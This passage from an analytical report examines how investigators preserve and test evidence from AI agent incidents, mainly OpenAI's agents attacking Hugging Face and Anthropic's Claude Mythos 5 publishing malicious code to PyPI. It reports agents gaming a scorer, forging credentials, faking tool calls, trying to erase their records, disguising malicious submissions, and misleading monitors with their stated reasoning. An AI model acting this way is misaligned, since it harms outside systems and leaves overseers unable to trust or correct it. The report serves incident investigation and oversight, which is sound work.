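The sixth question matters a great deal when a developer supplies data on request. In the Hugging Face case, the main message board was stored in the cache of Artifactory, the package server. The copy of that cache contained about 20 million files and folders. METR worked directly with only the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz", which the agents usually used to mark messages, and examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher. An extract like this has a different hash from the original, so the register needs to include both hashes and the search that produced the extract.

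METR also received its transcripts in instalments, about 285 at first and later an overlapping set of 1,196. A reviewer in that position should hash every dataset on arrival, which takes little effort and lets later investigators confirm that they have received the same data.

### The preservation dates in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI published a detailed chronology, so readers can compare when it preserved evidence with when agents could have altered that evidence.

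| Date (UTC) | Event | Consequence for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights on the package server | They may be able to alter its records |
| 4 July, late | The server becomes unavailable | Recovery work may change files and memory |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline and preserves its storage | First known copy |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online | New records begin |
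| 8 July | Agents start new message boards on the rebuilt server | The copy of 5 July cannot include these |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents steal a signing key and forge an administrator's credentials | They may be able to alter the new records |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of the machine under the server, then administrator rights over the whole cluster | Their power to alter records grows |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the message board and begins rebuilding | Only known copy of the main board |

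On 5 July OpenAI correctly preserved the old server's storage before putting a replacement into service. That storage may be good evidence of the agents' earlier notes and the first break-in. But by then agents had held administrator rights for nine days, and they had been able to run their own commands on the server since 29 June. Staff had also been trying to restore the service for some time before they recognised a security incident at 19:50 that day. OpenAI did not mention capturing the server's memory, which could have shown what the agents' programs were doing.

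The scope of the 5 July copy is also unclear. OpenAI's chronology includes a second Artifactory instance, where agents first held a two-way exchange on 17 June, but OpenAI did not say whether it preserved that one too. OpenAI's online timeline also lists the rebuilt server under 8 July, two days later than its technical report does. One date may be when the server came online and the other when the work was finished, and a custody register would resolve the discrepancy.

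The 20 July copy matters more because METR used it to describe how the agents collaborated. METR warned of possible tampering because agents had administrator rights on the cluster by 19 July. However, according to OpenAI's chronology, agents had already forged administrator credentials for the package server itself on 13 July, so tampering was feasible for about a week rather than about a day. The 5 July copy does not help because it predates the board.

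METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. It had seen them try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and they had little reason to do so. METR's main findings seem to hold even if some messages were deleted. Deletions would make its count of more than 70,000 messages too low but would not undo the evidence that hundreds of agents took part in the attack. Conclusions that depend on a message being absent are weaker.

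OpenAI's responders also changed the evidence. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and shut down six of the agents' pods (groups of containers). They wiped and reinstalled the worker machines they knew agents had compromised, and started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. These were sensible ways to stop an intruder with such wide access. OpenAI did not report what time of day the message board was copied, so readers cannot tell whether the copy was made before or after these changes. It also did not report whether staff imaged the machines before wiping them.

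That omission affects at least one of OpenAI's findings. From 9 July an agent tried to plant a malicious container image in the package server's cache, under the name of a trusted one. (A container image is the template from which a container starts, not a forensic image.) OpenAI wrote that it found no evidence that any internal workload downloaded or ran the substitute. One place to look for such evidence is the store of downloaded images on each worker machine. If OpenAI wiped some of those machines without copying them, the finding depends more on whatever logs survived elsewhere.

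An entry for 17:11 on 19 July records a "cleanup" and the deletion of pods and volumes that agents had created, but not who carried these out. The agents may have removed their own traces, or staff may already have been at work, although OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs only at 17:37. Investigators could probably find out from the cluster's audit log, if it survives.

OpenAI handled some of the evidence outside its own systems more carefully. The agents had stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI called Organization 1. OpenAI described a controlled process to preserve those files and remove them from public view. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Deleting the files without preserving them would have destroyed one of the first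 links between OpenAI's investigation and Hugging Face's.

OpenAI's technical report contains no hashes or custody records, and neither does METR's description of the data. OpenAI may well have both, since forensic firms such as CrowdStrike routinely create them. But while they remain private, readers must rely on OpenAI's account of when the copy was made and what happened to it before METR received the extract. Publishing the hashes now would let later investigators confirm that they have the data METR used, but it could not show that the data were intact in July.

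### Preserving evidence on the scale of petabytes

OpenAI's search for other incidents involves far more data, 50 petabytes, and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). OpenAI expected the work to take months, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

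According to *50 петабайт улик* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, the review runs AI models on about 7,000 Nvidia accelerator chips and works backwards through the records month by month. The models look for agents that changed websites, bypassed access controls or used passwords and other credentials. Several rounds of filtering narrow the results, and staff then spend between 45 minutes and several days on each remaining case. The reported cost works out at about $3 an hour for each accelerator, so most of the money may be going on running the models and relatively little on storage.

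Reading 50 petabytes at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 58 days. A conventional image would also require another 50 petabytes of storage, and the systems would keep changing during the copying. ISO/IEC 27037 allows partial acquisition when a system is too large to copy in full or too important to switch off, but responders then have to explain what they selected and why. Four measures can replace full imaging.

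The first is a retention order, which puts the freeze on deletion in writing. It should name the systems and dates it covers, and each system's owner should confirm in writing that automatic deletion has stopped. The order also needs a review date, because keeping everything forever would be expensive and would create privacy risks for people whose data are in the records. A developer may have separate legal duties to preserve evidence, and these can outlast the order.

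Write-once storage protects the records from people and programs that ignore the order to preserve them. It accepts new data but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Some services let an administrator lift the restriction, which is a serious weakness when the intruder may have administrator rights. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The locked copies should therefore be kept in a separate account whose credentials are not stored in the main system.

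Autonomys, which sells permanent storage, argued that the Hugging Face case lacked records protected in this way. OpenAI's technical report does not contain enough detail about its log storage to confirm that. Autonomys conceded the main limitation: "A record can be complete, unalterable, and still be the wrong record."

A hash manifest, which lists each file with its size and hash, makes it possible to detect later changes without a second copy of the data. If the 50 petabytes were stored as 500 million files of 100 megabytes each, their SHA-256 hashes would take up only 16 gigabytes. A single hash of the manifest then covers the entire collection, and an outsider can keep that hash. Creating the manifest requires reading all the data once, unless the storage system calculated suitable hashes when the files arrived. A hundred machines sharing the work, each reading 10 gigabytes a second,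 would finish in about 14 hours if the storage could deliver data that fast.

A developer can also arrange the hashes in a tree, hashing neighbouring pairs together, then pairs of the results, until one value remains. If an outsider holds that final value, the developer can give them one transcript from a collection of 500 million files, along with 29 other hashes, and they can check that the transcript was in the collection when the developer fixed the value. The developer does not have to reveal any other file. This check covers only files that were in the collection to begin with.

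Finally, responders take targeted snapshots, with full images of the systems that the intruder controlled or could easily have altered. In the Hugging Face case, this would have meant the package server and its database, the compromised worker machines and the systems that managed the cluster. If responders had scheduled daily snapshots of the rebuilt package server starting on 6 July and stored them out of the agents' reach, investigators could have compared successive versions of the message board. They would still have missed any message that agents wrote and deleted between snapshots.

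OpenAI's staff are searching backwards, so they reach the oldest records last, but automatic deletion normally removes the oldest first. The freeze therefore has to cover the whole period being searched before the search starts. Other organisations' records are at risk too. According to The News International, OpenAI revealed in early October that agents had broken into a New South Wales government website in June. A website that kept its logs for 90 days would have deleted the relevant ones by October. OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Each alert should include the exact times of the suspected activity and a request to stop deleting logs, even if OpenAI has not yet worked out what its agents did on the organisation's systems.

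## Evidence peculiar to AI agents: transcripts, reasoning and the model itself

Disk images and server logs can show that a program sent a request to Hugging Face, but not what instructions the agent behind it had received, what reasons it wrote down or whether it would do the same again. To answer those questions, a reviewer needs the agent's transcript, the settings of the test it was taking and, ideally, the model itself.

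Developers guard this material closely. In its own security rules, METR (2026) also classes hidden chains of thought and the outputs of private models as sensitive, and details of training processes and internal incidents as highly sensitive. It still considers such material necessary for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and see complete transcripts or environments.

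### What to request

A verifier first needs full transcripts, with the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

The prompts show what the agent could reasonably think it was allowed to do. ExploitGym's prompts included an instruction to use one particular vulnerability and a warning that any other approach would fail, so the attack on Hugging Face is hard to excuse as a misunderstanding. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents were looser. Anthropic acknowledged that none of them listed the systems in scope or limited where Claude could search.

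Tool and network settings show what the agent could do, which may differ from what the prompt described. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine. Without the settings, a reviewer could not tell that the model had no working way to stop.

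Safeguard settings matter because both companies ran these tests without the filters that normally block hacking, so the incidents are not evidence that those filters failed. Anthropic later ran its filters on the transcripts of its first three incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three.

The scoring code can explain behaviour that otherwise looks senseless. Agents in the Hugging Face case worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past this check. As METR understood it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

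Developers save many versions of a model during training, and these can behave differently, so the model's name alone does not identify the exact version. On Anthropic's test for biased reasoning, where 1 is the best score and 10 the worst, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and 1.7 late in it. The reviewer should ask for the exact saved version, its hash and the settings the developer used to run it.

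Training records help show where the behaviour came from. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible.

The records also showed a staff decision that nobody could have learned about from the transcript of the incident. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

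### Why a transcript is a claim to be tested

The parts of an agent's transcript come from different sources. The developer's software supplies the instructions, and the model writes the reasoning and the tool calls. The results come from the machine that runs the tools, and an agent that gains control of that machine may be able to change them. METR found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of its transcripts. All of them were small tests that were easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

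Transcripts can also have unintended gaps. The agents' containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the transcript and the agent's memory. Messages the agent had posted on the message board survived, and one agent reasoned about finding messages there that it did not remember sending. METR estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4% of what the agents did after discovering the board.

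Other transcripts seem to end too early. A script that one agent had left running posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. METR thought the agent was probably still running then too, although the script might have kept running after the agent stopped.

Some agents tried to trigger resets on purpose. METR found no case where this worked, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened. METR's confidence that none succeeded rests partly on the long series of failures that agents had reported on the board.

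The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:20 at step 60. This method would place step 50 at 10:10, even if a download at step 45 took 15 minutes and step 50 actually happened at about 10:17.

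To measure the error, METR hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. However, known times tend to cluster, so the test is less informative about long stretches without one. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for these were within a few minutes. The estimates are usually accurate enough to establish which day an agent joined the attack, but not which of two agents acted first when they were a minute apart.

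False results, gaps and missing times have the same remedy, which is to match each important action to a record that the agent could not write to. If a transcript shows an upload, the receiving website should have logged it with a time from its own clock. A match confirms that the upload happened and when. An upload that appears only in the website's log suggests a gap in the transcript or the involvement of another agent.

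Whether a record qualifies depends on what the agents controlled at the time. The package server's records stopped qualifying once the agents had administrator rights on it. Hugging Face's logs are better evidence, except any stored on servers the agents had taken over.

Anthropic corrected two details of its September assessment a day after publishing it. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, had removed a malicious package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes. An internal research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. Details like these need checking against outside records. PyPI's logs could settle the first point, and logs from the neighbouring systems could settle the second.

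Some actions, such as reading a file on the agent's own machine, leave no outside trace. A careful investigator would then report that the transcript contains a command to read the file, not that the agent read it.

### Why stated reasoning does not settle motive

The chain of thought is often the best clue to why an agent acted. Agents in the Hugging Face case wrote openly about cheating, and METR found none that planned to disguise its reasoning to fool the scorer. METR used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 agents cited getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 cited helping other agents. Most gave more than one reason. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

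Even with perfect labels, these figures would show only what the agents wrote. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. The text can't show whether it would have stopped if its peers had. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the model without its peers' messages.

An agent's actions can also reveal something that its reasoning leaves out. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but one agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the description "isolated diagnostics", which would have misled anyone who read it.

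Reading a model's reasoning can make an observer less accurate. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Reasoning helped in the case of the internal research model, whose attack the monitor caught only because the model had described the harm there. A human reviewer could also be misled by a model's reasoning. Reviewers can guard against this by reading the actions first and writing down a judgement, then reading the reasoning and noting what changed.

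### Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos 5

In Anthropic's most worrying incident, Mythos 5 was assigned to hack a fictional company. The model read that one of the company's simulated users regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered, so it registered the name and published malicious code under it. Because the internet connection was real, the code went onto the real PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

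Throughout the run, Mythos 5 generally described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic took this at face value in its July report. Anthropic later used four methods to test whether the model believed it, and has published the transcript so that others can repeat the work.

1. Reading the reasoning. Researchers compared what the model wrote with the evidence it had just received. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. In 72% it treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it ignored the question. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that this PyPI was probably simulated. Read alone, this looks like an honest mistake.

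The researchers then showed each tool result, without the earlier conversation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and the original model was not, but the model was evidently able to recognise the evidence. Three cases made up 1.1% of the results, which implies that the percentages are based on roughly 270 results, although the transcript has 1,881 numbered actions.

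2. Asking follow-up questions. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answer. Soon after it had committed to the upload, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%. The acknowledgement rate was 13% in ordinary questioning but 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

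When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. However, the answers come from reruns in which a human interrupted, and the wording of the question affected them.

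3. Resampling with edited evidence. Researchers returned to two points before the upload, actions 58 and 67, and changed the preceding text to make the internet look more real or more fake. They let the model continue for five turns, while another Claude model invented the results of its tool calls. At action 67, evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw.

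An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet had a much stronger effect. No run then continued with the original upload route, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. In a separate test, researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

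4. Looking inside the model. Researchers used a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into written explanations. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated (19%), the explanation suggested that they were real. The same tool found consistent signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%). These tools can invent explanations, and a phrase such as "building a justification" may simply describe an answer that argues for continuing. Anthropic considers this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own.

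Anthropic places the most trust in the reasoning and the follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The resampling is more informative about motive, though, because it tests whether changing the model's apparent belief also changes its actions. Moderate evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, so its stated belief was probably not what kept it going. But a plain statement of fact did stop the original plan, which doesn't fit with complete indifference to harm. The effect of the scope reminder suggests that the model continued in good part because it had already started.

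The resampling also has weaknesses. The edited text and invented results may not resemble a real environment, and each rerun starts from a transcript in which the model has already begun to go wrong. To avoid the second problem, Anthropic also started models afresh in simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, with a sample of 150 runs. These rates show that the incident was not a fluke, but they do not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the exercises were in fact simulated, so a model that said so was correct.

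### What an investigator loses without the model

METR couldn't run any of these experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post of METR's report titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that METR apparently couldn't run ablation experiments, which remove one factor at a time to see what changes. Without such experiments, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the agents would have attacked if they had known how the scorer worked, or whether a reminder of the rules would have stopped them.

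A related model is a poor substitute for the model involved in an incident. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Opus 5 declined to continue in every rerun, while Mythos 5 declined in only about 23%. An investigator with access only to Opus 5 might have concluded that the attack was a very unlikely accident.

The model could also help to verify the transcript. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the original model should assign fairly high probabilities to most of its own recorded reasoning. Passages that somebody inserted or rewrote may stand out because their probabilities are low. This check does not work for tool results, which the model did not write.

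OpenAI had serious reasons to encrypt the model, since an intruder could steal a usable copy or an employee could misuse it. But an encrypted model can be recovered as long as someone keeps the key, and access can be restricted without being cut off entirely. In most resampling, the model only reads text and writes its next step. Nobody has to carry out that step, and a second model can simulate the result. Anthropic reran its own internal research model this way, even though that model had broken into an outside system. But Anthropic's incidents were simpler, since each run involved one agent working alone.

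The main dangers are theft while the model is decrypted and a mistake in isolating it. Isolation mistakes caused all four of Anthropic's incidents, so the computer should be physically disconnected from any network, not just configured to block connections. The developer's staff can operate it while the reviewer chooses the edits and watches the reruns. Two people can each hold part of the key, and a log can record every query. With these precautions, the value of controlled tests generally outweighs the added risk. If the developer can't yet isolate the model safely, it should keep the encrypted copy and set a date for reconsidering access.

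Even with access, an investigator could not recreate the whole attack, because so many agents were exchanging messages that small early differences could have changed what happened later. But a reviewer could take one agent at the moment it discovered the message board, vary what it read there and measure how often it joined in.

If a developer withholds an item, the reviewer can often use something weaker and should state in the report which substitute it was.

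| Evidence | Questions it answers | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts with unedited reasoning | What did the agent do, and what reasons did it write? | Tool calls and results alone, or victims' logs |
| Prompts | What task and limits did the developer set? | The agent's own description of its task |
| Tool and network settings | What could the agent reach, and could it stop? | Commands that worked or failed in the transcript |
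| Exact model version | Do tests on this model apply to the incident? | A signed statement of the model's name and training stage |
| Safeguard settings | Which filters and monitors were running? | Records of alerts and blocked requests |
| Scoring code | What would have earned a pass? | The published description of the test, which may differ from the developer's set-up |
| Training records | Where did the behaviour come from, and did training reward it? | Interviews with staff, or tests of earlier versions |
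| The model itself | Would it act this way again, and what would stop it? | Experiments that the developer runs for the reviewer, or tests on a related model |
| Records the agent could not write to | Did the action happen, and when? | Agreement between several agents' transcripts |

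## Testing whether the records are complete and were read correctly

A reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion from genuine, unaltered transcripts if the important ones are missing. A developer has far more records than a reviewer can use, so its staff run a search and hand over the results. The reviewer never sees what the search missed, and cannot tell from the results that anything is missing. The people or AI models reading the records can also overlook important evidence in a complete collection, so completeness and reading need separate tests.

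### How METR measured its own gaps

METR began its first visit to OpenAI with about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. It asked for more, and by the end of that visit it had about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries. OpenAI's staff had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, the vulnerabilities the agents had used and the folder that held the board. Such a search is useful for learning how the break-in happened but poor for counting the agents that took part, because it is more likely to find those whose transcripts contain the expected words.

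METR used the message board to test the selection. Agents had posted there whether or not OpenAI later picked their transcripts, so the messages were a separate record of which agents had been active. METR took 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six.

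OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. Its staff started with 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. After allowing for matches the staff had missed, this meant that METR had written its second draft with records of roughly 30% of the attackers' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It took the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the two models known to be involved, and supplied every one that contained the name of the board's folder followed by "zz", the agents' usual prefix. The rule selected 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer can work out in advance what such a rule will miss, in this case other models, other tests and agents that never accessed the board.

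Two details about these sets remain unexplained. Together they contain about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original 285 did not come up in the simpler search. OpenAI's staff had also included the name of the board's folder among the signs they looked for in the first search, yet searching for that name alone later produced four times as many transcripts. They presumably applied a further filter the first time, or searched fewer records. A list of keywords can't show this, so a reviewer should ask for the exact search, the number of records it covered and the number left after each step.

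METR then traced another 100 random messages, this time in the combined set. Its methodology appendix gives these results:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
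| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the counts in METR's text add up to 100, because the text lists six messages between the 93 and the one failure instead of seven. METR probably entered one message twice, since it describes one of the three late messages as the output of a script.

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the dataset contained only a bit over 90% of the board's activity, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. Findings about which agents took part can rely on the higher figure, but a finding that a particular agent did not do something has to rely on the lower one, since the action may be in the missing part.

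Both figures concern messages, so agents that posted rarely hardly affect them. If OpenAI's search had missed 100 agents that each posted one message, their messages would make up about 0.16% of the roughly 63,000 non-file messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would include none of them about 85% of the time. To check for missing agents, a reviewer should instead pick names at random from the board and look for a transcript for each.

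Agents that communicated outside the main board are harder to count. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. METR thought this was consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate carefully. Agents had set up a different board on Artifactory five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that these other channels carried only a small share of the traffic. But OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board, so they would probably not include an agent that used only other channels.

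The larger set of transcripts changed METR's account as well as its confidence. After the second visit, METR could sort the messages into basic categories but was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Once it had nearly all the transcripts, it could see which agents had written and read each message and what they were working on at the time. It could then piece together the large projects to cheat the scorer that the attack had grown out of.

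### What a random sample can show

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen items for gaps and finds none. If the true share of missing items were p, the chance of 100 clean checks would be (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If more than about 3% of the items were missing, 100 checks would all come back clean less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives the approximate upper bound on the share missing, so 300 clean checks lower it to about 1%. The size of the collection hardly matters, provided that the reviewer chooses items at random.

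Searches need two further measures, precision (the share of results that are genuine) and recall (the share of genuine cases that the search finds). Precision is easy to measure because the reviewer only has to read the results. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it got ten results and judged that between three and six were genuine, a precision of 30 to 60%.

Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the cases that the search missed. One solution is for the reviewer to add known examples to the records, perhaps 50, without telling whoever runs the search, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 48, the estimated recall is 96%. But with only 50 examples, the 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 99.5%. A search with a true recall of only 86% would still find 48 or more of the 50 about one time in 40.

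The same calculation gives these intervals for the traces in the Hugging Face case:

| Trace | Found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, METR's attack messages, as searched by OpenAI | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16 to 68% |
| First set, OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20 to 30% |
| Final set, traced to an agent | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6 to nearly 100% |
| Final set, traced to a specific action | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86 to 97% |

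Even 15 messages were enough to show that the first set was badly incomplete, but not to measure how much was missing. METR's "well over 95%" is a fair best estimate, but 100 messages alone don't quite justify that much confidence.

These intervals account only for chance in sampling, not for mistakes in matching messages to transcripts, which can be just as large. When METR and OpenAI looked for the same 15 messages in the same transcripts, OpenAI found twice as many as METR.

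### Searching millions of transcripts for a few incidents

Anthropic, by contrast, was looking for a handful of incidents that might not exist. It began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs. To work that quickly, it relied on AI agents to do the searching. The search covered runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet.

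That belief was wrong for the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, which staff found only in August. Reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would apparently not have revealed it, because the January run in which it happened was not among them. All four incidents happened in environments from the same contractor, and in the fourth the model got out by the same route as the internal research model had. Starting from a list of every run in that contractor's environments, connected or not, might have helped, because that list should have included the January run.

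Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. They came from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and from training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then read those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

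Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it started its large scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the scan had been needed to find them. Finding four out of four known cases gives a 95% interval for the scan's recall of about 40 to 100%. Even that is generous, because staff who design a search with four cases in mind will tend to look for the features those cases share.

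A random sample of the discarded transcripts would not settle the matter either. The first stage discarded about 472 million. If a reviewer read 10,000 of them and found no incident, the upper bound on the share with incidents would be 0.03%, which still allows for about 142,000 transcripts. The four known incidents together involved only seven runs. Random samples detect common failures well, but a reviewer needs planted cases to test for rare ones.

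The planted cases should go in before the first stage, because each stage can miss incidents and the losses compound. If the first stage keeps 95% of genuine incidents and the second recognises 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The same problem applies to OpenAI's 50-petabyte review, which has several rounds of filtering. The cases also need to vary, because similar incidents can leave different traces. For example, an agent that reaches the internet through an internal server, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory, may leave fewer public addresses in its transcript than one with a direct connection.

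The large scan makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked another incident like the four it knows about. How much less likely depends on the scan's recall, which Anthropic's summary does not report. The wording also does not rule out less severe incidents.

### Why two similar searches do not confirm each other

When a second search finds nothing new, it is tempting to conclude that the first was complete. This can be justified if the two searches work independently. Suppose one search finds 40 cases and another finds 30, of which 24 were already among the 40. The second search found 24 of the first one's 40 cases, so its recall is about 60%. If its 30 cases are 60% of the total, there are about 50 cases altogether:

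total ≈ (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The two searches have found 46 different cases, so about four are still missing.

Suppose instead that both searches look for web addresses, and that only 40 of the 50 cases contain one. Each finds the same 40, so the formula gives a total of 40 and wrongly implies that no cases are missing. The searches agree because they use the same method, and a third search for web addresses would miss the same ten cases.

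METR's trace was a better test than another keyword search because it started from the board and worked back to the transcripts. But it shared one weakness with OpenAI's selection, which also depended on the agents' use of that board. In general, a second search should start from a different record or look for a different kind of sign, such as changes on the target system instead of words in a transcript. Ideally, someone who has not seen the first search would design the second.

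Two copies of the same AI model also search in similar ways. An analysis agent that METR used failed to state clearly that the "isolated diagnostics" submission to Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another copy to review the episode, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern. One reason it gave was that other agents on the board had approved the submission. Treating the second copy's answer as a check on the first would have made the conclusion less accurate.

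### When a model involved in the attack reads the evidence

METR had little choice but to use AI to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts. A person reads perhaps 20,000 tokens an hour, so a transcript of five million tokens would take about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing many others, and spent roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free. But about 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol.

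METR caught several kinds of error by analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched for anything interesting and made many claims that did not hold up, although it also found some real conflicts between agents. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so METR worried that its examples might be too charitable about deception or might exaggerate how impressive and well organised the agents were.

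The structured searches had problems too. METR ran 12 sweeps of the full set, in which the model read each transcript piece by piece and listed passages that showed a particular behaviour. An early sweep for deception missed the faked tool calls. METR noticed them in follow-up work and ran a dedicated sweep, which found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of faking but missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. If that sweep found 80% of the transcripts with faking, the true number would be 120 (96 / 0.8).

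The definition of tampering affected the results as much as recall did. One sweep suggested that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria gave about 50%. In another analysis, a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, could not reliably distinguish transcript tampering from other ways of tricking the scorer, so METR combined the two categories in its charts.

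METR checked what it could, but its checks were limited. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight what was important. Individual messages and lines of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context. For some of the anecdotes in its report, METR could not read enough of the transcript to verify what had happened. It also had little time to read the results of three of the 12 sweeps, including the latest one on evading security checks.

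METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have spotted any. METR believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but no team of people could have covered the material in six days.

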